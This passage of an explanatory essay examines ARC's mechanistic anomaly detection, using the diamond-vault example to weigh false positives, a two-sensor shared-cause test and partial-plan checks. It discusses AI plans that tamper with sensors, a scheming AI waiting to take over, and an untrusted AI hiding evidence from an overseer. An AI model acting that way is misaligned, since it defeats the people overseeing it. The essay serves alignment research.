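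π itself must also be nearly complete. If the best explanation anyone can find covers only 95% of the good readings on the clean set, the overseer will flag the other 5% whatever the value of ε. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* calls the anomaly-detection approach its most promising way to tell mechanisms apart, but says that for it to work in the worst case, every possible behaviour must have an explanation. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. A counterexample, meaning a regular behaviour that no heuristic argument accounts for, could be an obstacle to the whole approach.

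### Searching the subsets

A list of a thousand mechanisms has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹, too many to check one by one. If the reasons are disjoint, the overseer only has to check whether the one reason behind the new reading is rare enough to drop. If the reading depends on several mechanisms together, the problem is harder. Dropping a mechanism loses some of the clean set and some of the new reading, and the overseer wants to lose as much of the new reading as possible without losing more than ε of the clean set. If the losses simply add up, this is the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every large case exactly, though fast methods get close. If the mechanisms interact, the losses don't simply add up, and knapsack methods no longer apply.

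In the forum comments, Charlie Steiner asked who would do the checking, because if a second AI is needed to tell whether the first is reasoning normally, a third might be needed to tell whether the second has been fooled. Christiano replied that there isn't supposed to be a second AI. Finding an explanation and a sub-explanation that fails on the new input are both search problems whose answers are easy to check, so he expects them to be easier from an alignment point of view. He didn't imagine running the search with the same AI techniques that produced the original system, and agreed that doing so would raise further problems of deception.

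His reply is more convincing for flagging a plan than for clearing it. Someone who finds a sub-explanation that covers the clean set but not the new plan can show it to the overseer, who can check both facts. Clearing the plan requires that no such sub-explanation exist, which a failed search doesn't establish. A weak search would therefore let thefts through. An untrusted AI doing the search could also withhold a sub-explanation that would have exposed the plan.

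The overseer also has to find π before searching its parts. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC describes finding explanations as a well-posed and plausibly tractable search problem. Christiano was more guarded in the 2022 Alignment Research Center post, writing that finding them looked hard and might well be impossible by any method.

### Whether this only redefines "the model knows"

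Kumar raised a more basic objection in the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, calling the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a situation where the predictor is right that the diamond will look safe, the predictor "knows" that the diamond won't really be safe, and the usual explanation for its prediction still holds. Kumar argued that the second condition rules out the third, so no situation could meet all three. It seemed to him that ARC had defined "the predictor knows P" to mean that a mechanistic explanation of its outputs starts from P, and had then declared the problem solved by proposing to search over explanations.

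Christiano answered that the plan could fail in many ordinary ways. There may be no suitable notion of explanation, no way to decide whether an explanation applies to an input, no way to limit the sub-explanations, or no efficient way to find explanations. He agreed that the plan also rests on a "fuzzier philosophical claim" that if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour in training also applies to the current input, then the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening. But he denied that this claim was true by definition, and described how someone might show it to be false.

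One way to test the method is to look for a model that intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms that no heuristic argument separates. A critic who distrusts the word "knows" can instead look for a plausible case in which ordinary training produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, but no heuristic argument distinguishes the tampering from the model's normal behaviour. If ARC ever manages to define and find heuristic arguments, researchers can also run the method on real networks and see whether it catches tampering. Success wouldn't prove that the method works on every real case, but Christiano thinks it would be stronger evidence than most alignment approaches can offer, because he sees no reason for the method to break down around human-level ability.

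Christiano is right that the claim could turn out to be false, but Kumar's complaint still has some merit. Until someone defines what counts as a heuristic argument, a defender can answer any proposed counterexample by suggesting that a better argument would have separated the two mechanisms. Christiano nearly conceded this when he compared the approach to a three-step plan whose last step is hard to judge before anyone knows how the first one went. ARC still hasn't finished the first step, which was to define an explanation.

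## Why harmless novelty is flagged as tampering

The overseer can tolerate an occasional false positive from a rare mechanism such as the backup lock. A situation unlike anything in the clean set causes more serious ones. Christiano shows why with a small diagram in the appendix to the Alignment Research Center post, in which the diamond can appear safe in three ways:

1. Nobody tries to steal it.
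2. Someone tries to steal it, and a clever defence stops them.
3. Someone steals it and alters the sensors to hide the theft.

The overseer wants to accept a successful defence and reject altered sensors. Christiano thinks that searching for a sub-explanation that fails on the new input can probably tell these two apart. But this anomaly detection "may work too well", in his words, and also distinguish a successful defence from a quiet night. If the clean set contains no attempted thefts, stopping a thief is as new as altering a camera, and the overseer may be equally suspicious of both. This can happen even if the predictor models the defence accurately.

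Suppose a thief arrives and the AI builds a wall to keep them out. The sub-explanation "nobody tries to steal it" accounts for every good reading on the clean set, so it is plausibly good for any tolerance ε. But it gives no reason to expect a diamond on camera once a thief has arrived, so the wall scores 0. The overseer can't remove this false positive by choosing a smaller ε, as they could with the billion types of object permanence, because walls account for none of the clean set. The wall would score 0 even if ε were zero.

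These false positives also do the most harm when the diamond is in danger. When there is no threat, an overseer who rejects a good plan can choose another. But when a thief is on the way, any plan that saves the diamond has to deal with the thief, so the overseer may flag every plan that works. Xu told Filan that with a naive version of the test, the AI basically can't take any actions.

### A million samples and a new year

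In the easier of Xu's two versions of the problem, new situations come from the same distribution as the clean set. The overseer can then approve every mechanism that operated on the clean set and flag anything else. A million clean samples limit how often unseen harmless mechanisms occur, just as they limit unseen tampering, so Xu puts the false positive rate at around one in a million. The overseer can lower it by collecting more samples.

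This is right for a single mechanism, but the rates add up. If a harmless mechanism has probability *p*, the chance that a million samples all miss it and the next situation uses it is

p × (1 − p)^1,000,000

With a clean set of a million samples, a harmless mechanism adds most to the expected false positive rate when it occurs in about one in a million situations. It then adds about 0.37 in a million, so a thousand mechanisms that rare would together produce a rate of about 370 in a million, or one in 2,700. The overseer can check for this by counting the mechanisms that appear exactly once in the clean set. If there are 370, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, is that about 370 in every million new situations will use a mechanism missing from the clean set.

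A low false positive rate on clean data is only reliable while the distribution stays the same. Under a benign shift, a mechanism that was absent from the clean set can suddenly become common. Xu gives the example of an AI that has only seen dates before 2024. A rule strict enough to catch the day-50 attack would also flag this AI on 1 January, when the year changes for every input at once. If the AI's outputs depend on the year, the false positive rate could rise from one in a million to 100% overnight. Collecting more samples from 2023 wouldn't prevent this, because none of them would contain the new year.

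Filan thought the example was significant, remarking that the date "seeps into a bunch of stuff". He brought up Sydney, the chatbot that Bing deployed, whose users insisted that the year was 2023 although nothing in its training had said so. The overseer also can't tell from the form of a date check that it is harmless, since "is it before 2024?" and "is it before day 50?" are the same kind of check. They differ in what the AI does when the answer changes.

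### Covering a coup

Every input is new in some respect, so Xu needs a reason why the overseer wouldn't flag them all. He argues that models handle new inputs by reusing general methods. A model that has learned to add will use the same algorithm on numbers larger than any it has seen. An AI journalist that has never covered a coup can still describe what its cameras show and send the report to the newspaper. Xu hopes the overseer would flag neither case, but would flag the journalist if it began making things up out of loyalty to one side.

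Filan replied with the example of an AI that commands the army in which the coup breaks out. The AI has to work out how to respond when part of its own army turns on it, which it has never had to think about before. Someone learning chess likewise has to start thinking about tempo and position. Both could be described as applying their usual general reasoning to a new problem, but a description that general also covers a scheming AI that behaves well until it can take over.

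Xu called this "an extremely valid objection" and restated it with a meteor heading for Earth. People would want the AI to do something extraordinary to deflect the meteor, but not to start a robot rebellion while everyone was distracted. Neither has happened before, and the overseer needs an account of the AI's usual reasoning that includes deflecting the meteor and excludes the rebellion. Xu's main response was to examine only why the diamond appears on camera, rather than everything the AI does.

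### Drills and nanobots

People who have worked on the problem disagree about how often harmless novelty would cause a flag. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI has never used nanobots, but it builds its own swarm and shoots down the ones carrying the diamond, which falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary would include this battle among the usual reasons the diamond is safe but exclude sensor tampering.

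According to Matolcsi, the rest of ARC agreed that a test based only on a set of examples would probably flag the nanobots, but disagreed with him about more ordinary cases. He expected constant false positives, whenever a robber brought a slightly different type of drill. His colleagues thought that if the AI was otherwise benign and wasn't tampering with sensors, only something more outlandish would trigger one.

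Matolcsi isn't sure this even counts as a disagreement, because ARC has no working algorithm for the test and no idea what one would look like, so nobody can try the test on a new drill. Researchers who take a more experimental approach have the same difficulty. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) write that finding a formal definition of an anomalous mechanism is arguably the biggest part of the problem. They list the shift between trusted inputs and normal new ones among the things that can make detection harder, and want experiments to find out how much it matters.

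Suppose the clean set includes robbers with drills, and the vault door has always held. If the explanation is that the steel is harder than the drill bit, it also covers a drill with a different motor, as long as the bit is no harder. If the explanation instead depends on the motor, speed and vibration of each drill model, it may not cover the new drill. The overseer can't just choose the broader explanation, because exposing the fake diamond required detail. Matolcsi's pessimism seems reasonable if the explanation has to be equally detailed about everything, including the drill, but his colleagues' view is more plausible if it can be detailed about the camera and vague about the robber's equipment.

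### When conditions change for existing detectors

Existing anomaly detectors don't use heuristic arguments, so they can't settle what ARC's test would do, but they do show that harmless change is a common source of false alarms. *NFAD* (2026), a paper on finding defects in images, reports that conventional detectors often get much worse when conditions change, and describes a benchmark that varies the background, lighting and viewpoint. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) tested detectors meant to recognise images of unfamiliar things, and found that they were likely to flag familiar things too if the style or quality of the image had changed. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal case, so guessing scores 50%. When the test counted altered images of familiar things as normal, even the method that held up best fell from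 72.85% to 66.17%.

A detector can also rank cases well and still raise too many false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones on a scale from 0 to 1, never changed by more than 0.0058. The ranking was almost as good as before, but more harmless prompts scored above the threshold.

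Shire and Kim changed the model and kept the prompts, whereas in the vault the predictor stays the same and the situations change. Their result is still a reason for caution about choosing a threshold on trusted data, which is one of the options Keenan and colleagues suggest for their own detector. A threshold that flags 5% of the trusted set may flag a very different share once the model or the situations change. Keenan and colleagues also count some unfamiliar inputs as anomalies to catch. They gave photographs of house numbers to a model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles, and counted it as a success when their method told the two kinds of image apart. An overseer who wants to accept harmless novelty would count the same result as a failure.

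A detector can sometimes separate harmless change from attack. *USAD* (2026) tested two detection statistics on a mild benign shift, a newer collection of photographs in the same categories as the original. The false alarm rate stayed below 10%, and both statistics caught every batch of images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier. With the threshold set to allow only 1% false alarms on the new photographs, they still caught 99.57% and 99.93% of the attacks. But the shift was small, the statistics compared batches of 50 images, and setting the threshold that way required examples of the harmless change, whereas an overseer has one plan to judge and may never have seen anything like it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that detection mostly got worse when they merely put more names into the prompts.

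### One theft in a thousand flags

Suppose an AI proposes 10,000 plans a day. One plan in a hundred is harmless but relies on something new, and one in 100,000 tampers with the sensors. The overseer flags every plan of both kinds and nothing else.

Over ten days, the AI proposes 100,000 plans. The overseer flags 1,000 harmless plans and the only one that tampers. No tampering was missed, but only about one flagged plan in a thousand tampers. If someone needs half an hour to examine each flagged plan, checking them all takes about 500 hours.

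If harmless novelty is much rarer, the same test works very well. At Xu's rate of one in a million, the overseer would see one false positive every hundred days. Ten plans would tamper with the sensors in that time, so ten of the eleven flags would be correct. An overseer can therefore take every flag seriously if only something as outlandish as a nanobot battle causes a false positive, but if a new drill is enough, people will soon learn that flags are nearly always false.

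The overseer could skip the review and reject every flagged plan. That would block only 1% of the harmless plans, but that 1% is likely to include the plans for dealing with new threats, which may be the reason for having a capable AI run the vault.

### Keeping to familiar mechanisms

Christiano's most modest reply is to accept the restriction and use the AI only where familiar mechanisms are enough. He thinks this AI could still outperform people, and that this would already reduce significant risks. In many cases it could carry out plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond's image reached the camera in the usual way. How much the AI could do under this restriction would depend on how its thinking is organised internally.

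An overseer could make more mechanisms familiar by staging robberies while building the clean set. If walls stop enough staged robbers, no plausibly good sub-explanation can leave walls out. But the overseer can stage only robberies they have thought of. The clean set also has limited room when the reasons are disjoint, because each one must account for more than a share ε of the good readings to be safe from deletion, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. With ε at 0.001, there is room for at most 999 such reasons. A smaller ε makes room for more, but tampering must then be rarer too.

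In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Vaniver objected that in the typical important case, people seem to want to do things for unusual reasons. If someone asks an AI for a safe cure for a cancer that nobody can yet treat, no earlier patient recovered for "the normal reason", so there is nothing to compare the cure with. Vaniver allowed that the approach might still work in this case because there is something like a normal reason for a patient to be healthy. It might not work for designing a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to collect its energy.

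Christiano accepted the point about the cure. He replied that you want the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason, but don't need them to stay healthy for the normal reason. He didn't claim to have a reliable way to separate the two, and said he was more confident in his choice of research focus than in the strategy he had proposed. He thought the version without a shift was already hard and useful, and that people probably couldn't say much about the shifted version until they had solved the one without a shift.

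This is a good reason to work on the easier problem first, but solving it is no substitute for solving the harder one. Vaniver's objection is strongest against an overseer who permanently restricts the AI to familiar mechanisms. People hope that advanced AI will cure diseases and deal with new dangers, and they often have no familiar mechanism for doing so.

### Adding to the approved list

Xu suggests another way to handle false positives. When the overseer flags something, people inspect it carefully. If it is harmless, they add its mechanism to the approved list, so the overseer flags only the first defence that uses a wall. If they find that the AI really has turned against people, they can retrain it on that case.

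Flagging unfamiliar situations for people to review could work well if the world changes slowly and people can judge the flagged cases. For example, people could recognise an attack by an AI that had behaved well for years, provided they caught it in time. Christiano likewise thinks that flagging unfamiliar situations for extra oversight may be acceptable as a defence against deceptive models, except when even a brief shutdown could cause a catastrophe or when people have no adequate way to judge a flagged case.

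The second of these applies to the vault. An inspector who examines a flagged plan may not be able to understand it or trust the footage, and the plan is also unlike any they have seen. Christiano says it is "absolutely necessary" for a method of eliciting latent knowledge to generalise to unfamiliar situations. Xu similarly thinks a method limited to the same distribution would be "not that useful" for this purpose, though it might catch some deceptive models.

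A mistake in the approved list is also worse than an ordinary oversight, because if an inspector wrongly approves a mechanism for altering cameras, the overseer will accept every later plan that uses it. In the example with 10,000 plans a day, a tired inspector who approves everything will be right 999 times in a thousand, but will add a form of tampering to the list after about ten days.

The list must also be updated when the sensors change. Filan asked what would happen if the AI improved the people who watch the cameras, perhaps by keeping them healthy or helping them concentrate. This would be beneficial, but it would also change how the readings are produced. Xu's fallback was to leave all such improvements to people. He suggested that if changes are slow, the overseer can collect a new clean set after each one. For example, an owner who adds a sixth camera can use the first five to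 check that the diamond is there, then include the sixth in the definition of a normal reading. If someone replaces all the cameras at once, there is no trusted camera left to check the new ones against.

Shire and Kim found that a similar repair works for their probes. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study. But they already knew those prompts were harmless. The owner of the vault would need cases where the diamond is certainly safe after the change, and these get harder to find as the change gets larger.

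### A safe diamond for any reason

Christiano and Xu put more hope in examining only part of the process. In Xu's version, a policy chooses an action, a predictor works out what the cameras will show, and an image classifier decides whether the footage contains a diamond. He first wanted to apply the test to all three together. Filan asked what would happen if the devil appeared and the AI had to beat him at chess to keep the diamond. The AI would never have thought about chess before, so its planning would be an anomaly.

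Xu replied that the overseer could leave the policy out, give the chosen action to the predictor, and check only whether the action leads to a diamond on camera for the usual reason, however the AI came up with it. Filan pointed out that someone would then have to find the boundary between planning and prediction inside a trained network, or build the network with separate parts. Xu said he imagined neither and didn't find this particular hope especially plausible. A separate predictor would need to be as good as the policy at foreseeing consequences, and he didn't know how to ensure that.

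Ignoring the planning isn't enough, because the predictor's explanation of why the diamond is still in the vault now involves a game of chess instead of a wall. Xu agreed that this was probably a different mechanism, and called it the central problem with unfamiliar situations. He wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but to be in the vault for any reason. The overseer would ignore walls, chess and nanobots, and examine only how the diamond's presence in the vault leads to its picture on the screen.

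This would remove most of the false positives that Matolcsi worries about, because drills and nanobots affect whether the diamond stays in the vault, not how the camera records it. A new camera would still be flagged, and so would new lighting if the explanation was too specific about light. But the overseer first has to work out where to cut the predictor's computation, and nothing inside the network labels the fact people care about, which is whether the diamond is in the vault.

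If the vault has only one camera, the clean set doesn't show where the usual explanation for a good reading should start. On every quiet night, nobody comes, the diamond stays put, light reaches the lens and the picture appears. If the overseer starts the explanation at "nobody comes", it excludes every successful defence. If they start it at "the camera sends a picture of a diamond", it also covers old footage. They want to start in between, but all three choices fit the clean set equally well. Christiano concludes that with a single sensor, defining a safe diamond as the normal reason for a good reading doesn't look fixable, because the definition can't distinguish one part of the causal path from another.

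## Using two sensors to accept a new defence and reject tampering

A second sensor can help the overseer decide where the explanation should start. Suppose a camera films the diamond, which sits on a pressure plate. On a quiet night, the camera shows a diamond because light bounces off it into the lens, and the plate registers the right weight because the diamond is pressing on it. These two processes are separate, but both depend on the diamond being there, and on whatever kept it there. The diamond's presence is therefore the latest cause that the two readings share.

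Xu needs a dividing line of this kind because he wants to allow any reason for the diamond being in the vault, but only the normal reason for it appearing on camera. He told Filan that the diamond stands for a person who is happy, healthy and alive. An AI may have to protect that person in ways nobody has tried, such as building a new kind of shield against meteors. Xu would accept any shield as long as the person looks well on camera because they are well.

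### Where the two histories meet

In the appendix to the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano calls the point where the causes of the two sensor readings meet their "least common ancestor". If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if a clever defence stops the thief, the causes meet at the diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors, they meet at the thief. The overseer wants to accept a new plan if the causes meet where they usually do, whatever happened before that point.

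Christiano also suggests a toy version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. One sensor watches the cell at (25, 25) and another watches the cell at (75, 75). In the training data, whenever the second sensor sees a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has passed over both. A glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it covers the 50 cells in 200 steps. An agent could produce the same readings by aiming a separate glider at each sensor and timing them correctly. It could also clear the debris between the sensors and send one glider across. Clearing debris may be new, but a single glider still causes both readings, so the overseer should accept it. Christiano expects that training a classifier would work in a world this small, but he thinks solving the problem through mechanistic anomaly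 detection would be harder and more informative.

Two sensors may not be enough to pick out a diamond, though. A fake with the right look and weight would satisfy both, and the latest shared cause might then be "something that looks and weighs like a diamond is on the plate". The original test exposed a fake by following the diamond's atoms from one frame to the next, but an overseer who accepts any reason for the diamond being there ignores much of that history. The overseer can still treat a fake as a different cause if the predictor represents it as a different kind of object, but not if the predictor represents only shape, shine and weight. A sensor that tests hardness might separate the two. Christiano uses two sensors as the simplest case, and hopes that the much richer relationships in the real world will help pick out the diamond.

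### One more condition on the explanation

Christiano changes the earlier procedure as follows:

1. Find an explanation π of why the camera and the plate often show a diamond together on the clean set.
2. Consider the sub-explanations that explain at least 1 − ε of this joint reading on the clean set.
3. Take a new input for which both sensors show a diamond. Keep only the sub-explanations that also explain the camera's reading and the plate's reading on this input, each taken separately.
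4. Among these, find the one that explains the least of the joint reading. If it explains very little, flag the plan.

The new condition in step 3 lets the overseer accept a wall. The sub-explanation "nobody tries to steal it", which made the earlier procedure flag the wall, no longer qualifies because it explains neither reading once a thief has arrived. To explain the camera's reading, the overseer has to include the wall keeping the diamond in place. The overseer also has to include the link between the diamond's presence and the two sensors agreeing, because nearly every joint reading on the clean set depends on it. With both included, the explanation accounts for the joint reading, so the overseer accepts the wall.

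For a theft, the overseer can include "the thief's tampering makes the camera look good" and "the thief's tampering makes the plate look good" in the explanation. They can leave out the link between the tampering and the agreement of the two sensors, since it explains very little of the clean set. The remaining explanation accounts for each reading on its own but not for both together, so the overseer flags the plan.

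### How much agreement comes from tampering

Xu supposes that the diamond is in the vault half the time during training. Each sensor then shows a diamond half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would show one a quarter of the time, but in fact they both do so half the time. The covariance is the difference:

0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Christiano and colleagues describe the same correction for circuits. If a circuit outputs 1 only when *k* apparently unrelated fair bits are all 1, the default estimate for the output is 2⁻ᵏ. A proof that two of the bits are almost always equal should roughly double that estimate. With two bits, the estimate rises from a quarter to a half, as it does for the two sensors.

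Now add some tampering. Let D be 1 if the diamond is there, and let T be 1 if someone makes both sensors show a diamond. Write A for the camera's reading and B for the plate's:

A = B = D + T

Suppose that D is 1 half the time, and that T is 1 once in 10,000 situations, independently of D. The sum comes to 2 if someone tampers while the diamond is there, but this is rare enough to ignore. Something that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a variance of p × (1 − p), so

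Var(D) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Var(T) = 0.0001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.0001

Cov(A, B) = Var(D) + Var(T) ≈ 0.2501

Tampering contributes about 0.04% of the covariance, and the diamond contributes the rest. With ε at 0.1%, the overseer can drop tampering's contribution but has to keep the diamond's. This would remain true until tampering occurred in about one in 4,000 situations.

Covariance describes many situations at once, while the overseer has to judge one plan. Xu admitted that it makes little sense to call two sensors correlated on a single input, and asked instead why both are on. One way to score this is to multiply the readings together and see where the result comes from:

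A × B = D × D + 2 × D × T + T × T

The joint reading of 1 comes entirely from D × D when the diamond is there and nobody has tampered, and entirely from T × T when the diamond is gone and someone has tampered. Dropping T × T leaves the joint reading at 1 in the first case and lowers it to 0 in the second. Each sensor's own reading, D + T, is still 1 in both cases, as step 3 requires.

These numbers depend on the vault being empty half the time. If the diamond is there in 99% of situations, Var(D) falls to 0.0099 and the share due to tampering rises to about 1%, ten times too much to drop. If the sensors always show a diamond, there is no covariance to explain. An overseer who uses covariance therefore needs a clean set that includes empty vaults that both sensors show as empty. An overseer who counts joint readings can drop T × T even when the diamond is there 99% of the time, because T ×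 T accounts for only about 0.01% of those readings. Christiano states the procedure in terms of the joint reading but illustrates it with covariances, which can give a different result.

### Pulling the five levers

In Xu's five-lever vault, a search for the easiest way to get good readings uses levers four and five to switch on the sensors, instead of using the first three to build a wall.

Tampering here has a separate cause for each sensor. Let N₁ be 1 if the camera shows a diamond by mistake, and let N₂ be the same for the plate. Suppose that each mistake happens once in 1,000 situations on the clean set, and that levers four and five cause these same mistakes on purpose. Then

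A × B = (D + N₁) × (D + N₂) = D × D + D × N₂ + N₁ × D + N₁ × N₂

The last term is 1 only when both sensors are wrong at once, which happens about once in a million situations. The overseer can drop it easily.

| Levers pulled | Cost | What can explain the camera | What can explain the plate | Lowest joint score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | The wall keeps the diamond there | The wall keeps the diamond there | 1 | Accept |
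| 4 and 5 | $2 | Lever 4 | Lever 5 | 0 | Flag |
| All five | $5 | The wall or lever 4 | The wall or lever 5 | 0 | Flag |

If the search has to find the cheapest plan that the overseer accepts, it now builds the wall.

Pulling all five levers keeps the diamond safe, but the overseer still flags it. Lever four explains the camera reading and lever five explains the plate reading, so the overseer can leave the wall out of the explanation. The joint reading then depends on N₁ × N₂, which the overseer can also leave out. The procedure checks whether the sensors could have agreed without the diamond, so it can reject a plan that protects the diamond but also tampers. Xu remarked in passing that it didn't really matter whether the chosen plan also pulled levers four and five. That is mostly true here, because the same wall is available for three dollars without the tampering.

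### Accepting each reading but not both

When Xu first described this, Filan asked whether he had misheard. The overseer was supposed to find an explanation on which the camera shows a diamond and the plate shows a diamond, but they don't both show one. Xu agreed that this "sounds absurd".

Ordinary logic doesn't allow it. Anyone who accepts A and accepts B has to accept "A and B". Probability doesn't allow it either, because the probability of both is at least

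P(A) + P(B) − 1

which is 1 if each is certain. No possible vault matches the explanation that the overseer is looking for.

An argument based on covariances can change the estimate for A × B while leaving the estimates for A and B at 1, because the joint reading has its own entry. In cumulant propagation, that entry is the product of the two averages plus their covariance, so it can change depending on which contributions to the covariance are included. With both averages at 1, a joint estimate of 0 requires a covariance of −1. This is impossible for real readings that are certain to be 1, since they don't vary, but the method doesn't check for this.

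Leaving out the covariance treats the sensors as independent, which still gives a joint estimate of 1. The overseer therefore has to make Xu's stronger assumption that the two mistakes never happen together.

Xu gave this as one reason not to base heuristic arguments on maximum entropy, which means choosing the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the known facts. Any real distribution in which A and B are certain also makes "A and B" certain, so the overseer couldn't drop the link between the mistakes. He also argued that working out which combinations of values a circuit can produce is very hard, so an estimator that had to rule out every impossible one would probably be too slow to use.

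This sits awkwardly with what ARC wants from an estimator. Christiano and colleagues want its estimates to respect any proof it receives, whatever other arguments come with it. For readings that are either 0 or 1, there is a very short proof that (1 − A) × (1 − B) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives

A × B ≥ A + B − 1

An estimator given this proof would have to put the joint reading at 1 or more whenever it put each sensor at 1. The condition applies only to proofs that someone has supplied, so the overseer can satisfy it by leaving this one out. But Christiano and colleagues also consider it a fault that cumulant propagation can give a circuit a probability below 0 or above 1. If they fixed this by making all estimates consistent with one another, the method could no longer put each sensor at 1 without also putting the joint reading at 1, and the two-sensor test would stop working.

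The overseer also can't treat "if A and B, then both" as one removable part of the explanation. Explaining almost any joint reading on the clean set requires that inference, so the overseer would have to keep it, and it would then cover the theft as well. The explanation has to make the inference separately for each source of agreement, so that the overseer can keep it for the diamond and drop it for tampering. Covariances make this easier because each source contributes separately, whereas logic uses the same rule for every case.

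### Keeping the diamond in one piece

The same freedom could cause the overseer to reject the wall. So far, D has stood for the diamond being there, whatever kept it there. Suppose the explanation goes back one step further, and splits D into Q, the diamond staying because nobody came, and W, the diamond staying because a wall stopped the thief. Then

D × D = (Q + W) × (Q + W) = Q × Q + 2 × Q × W + W × W

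If the clean set contains no thieves, W is always 0 there and W × W contributes nothing, so the overseer could drop W × W without losing any of the clean set. When a thief comes and the wall holds, W still explains the camera and the plate separately, but nothing explains both together, so the wall scores 0, the same as tampering.

Christiano's sketch avoids this because a clever defence first leads to "diamond safe", and the variance of "diamond safe" then leads to the covariance of the sensors. The sensors agree because the diamond is there, regardless of what kept it there. This explanation would be natural for a predictor that stores the diamond's presence in one place and uses it for every sensor. It is less natural for a predictor with one set of rules for quiet nights and another for attempted robberies, each leading directly to the readings. The overseer would need a reason to combine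 Q and W that wasn't also a reason to combine D and T. Neither Christiano nor Xu gives a general rule for this.

The shared-cause procedure is therefore more promising as a way to describe what the overseer wants than as a way to find it in a network. Christiano wrote in 2022 that the procedure looked plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but that it depended on the details of how explanations and attributions work. He said that he and Xu had mostly set it aside until they had those details. The Alignment Research Center now lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of its plan for aligning a powerful AI. Even with a suitable explanation, tampering through hired agents or by the robber would raise further problems.

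### When the AI improves the sensors

The procedure assumes that the sensors work much as they did on the clean set. If two people watch the cameras, the AI might improve their health or concentration, as Filan imagined, or help them talk to each other. Their reports may then become more accurate, but how often they agree may also change.

Better eyesight or concentration needn't cause a problem. Suppose the diamond is there half the time, and each of the two people notices it 90% of the time, independently of the other. Neither ever reports a diamond that isn't there. The covariance of their reports is 0.2025. If the AI helps them notice the diamond 99% of the time, the covariance rises to about 0.245. The diamond still causes the extra agreement, so the overseer can explain it in the usual way, unless the explanation of how people recognise diamonds is so specific that it doesn't cover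 people who are more alert than usual.

Conversation between the two people is harder to handle. Suppose the second person stops watching and repeats whatever the first one says. The latest shared cause of their reports is then the first person's belief, not the diamond. If nobody talked on the clean set, the overseer may flag a safe diamond because the second report has a new cause. If the overseer adds conversations to the clean set to prevent this, an AI can get two good reports by fooling the first person, and the reports will agree for a reason that now counts as normal. So if one sensor starts to depend on the other, a change that makes each sensor more accurate can make the pair less useful.

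Filan thought the problem might be very widespread, since almost anything good that an AI did could improve some sensor. More reliable electronics, for instance, would improve the cameras. Xu's fallback was to leave such improvements to people, who could still ask the AI for things that they can pick out by a shared cause. Someone who has often had a strawberry in front of them could ask for another to appear there for the normal reason. They could ask for iron in the same way and use it to build something. Xu found it much less clear how they could ask for a better camera, though he wasn't sure that this was a problem.

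His proposal for adding cameras gradually fits the shared-cause procedure fairly well. Until the owner has used the first five cameras to build a new clean set, their agreement still defines "the diamond is there", and Xu expects the AI to ignore the sixth camera when choosing what to do. Afterwards, the owner can look for the shared cause of all six readings. Filan described this as gradual in the sense that some subset of the sensors always stays the same. Xu thought it should work, but said he hadn't thought it through and considered the question mostly outside his current work.

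Adding cameras one at a time doesn't make the old ones harder to fool. If a thief can deceive all five, the new clean set may include thefts the owner has labelled as safe diamonds. The sixth camera might expose some of these thefts if its reading differs from the others. Any theft that also fools the sixth will stay in the set, and the owner has to choose an ε large enough to allow for it.

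## Removing parts of a plan to see whether the sensors disagree

In the shared-cause procedure, the overseer relies on the clean set to learn why the two sensors usually agree. ARC has also considered a test that compares a plan only with unfinished versions of itself. David Matolcsi calls the idea behind this test the fragility of sensor tampering. If someone tampers with only half of the sensors, the sensors may contradict one another.

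When an honest defence fails because a step was removed, the sensors usually still agree. Suppose the AI plans to lock the vault, and someone deletes that step. The robber takes the diamond, and every camera shows an empty vault. If only half of a tampering plan is carried out, however, one camera can show a diamond while another shows an empty vault.

The overseer can check this without carrying out any partial plans, by giving the predictor only some of the actions and looking at the footage it predicts. If the cameras would disagree for any subset of the actions, the overseer rejects the plan.

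Suppose a robber is on the way to a vault with two cameras. An honest plan has two actions, shutting a steel door and bolting it, and the robber gets in unless the AI does both. In a tampering plan, the AI ignores the robber and feeds old footage into each camera.

| Plan | Actions kept | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | None | Empty | Empty | Yes |
| Honest | Shut the door | Empty | Empty | Yes |
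| Honest | Bolt the door | Empty | Empty | Yes |
| Honest | Both | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| Tampering | None | Empty | Empty | Yes |
| Tampering | Old footage into camera 1 | Diamond | Empty | No |
| Tampering | Old footage into camera 2 | Empty | Diamond | No |
| Tampering | Both | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |

The complete plans produce identical readings, so the difference between them shows only when parts are removed. A plan with all four actions would keep the diamond safe, but the overseer would still reject it because, without the bolt and one of the recordings, the robber would get in and the cameras would disagree.

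### Defences that nobody has seen before

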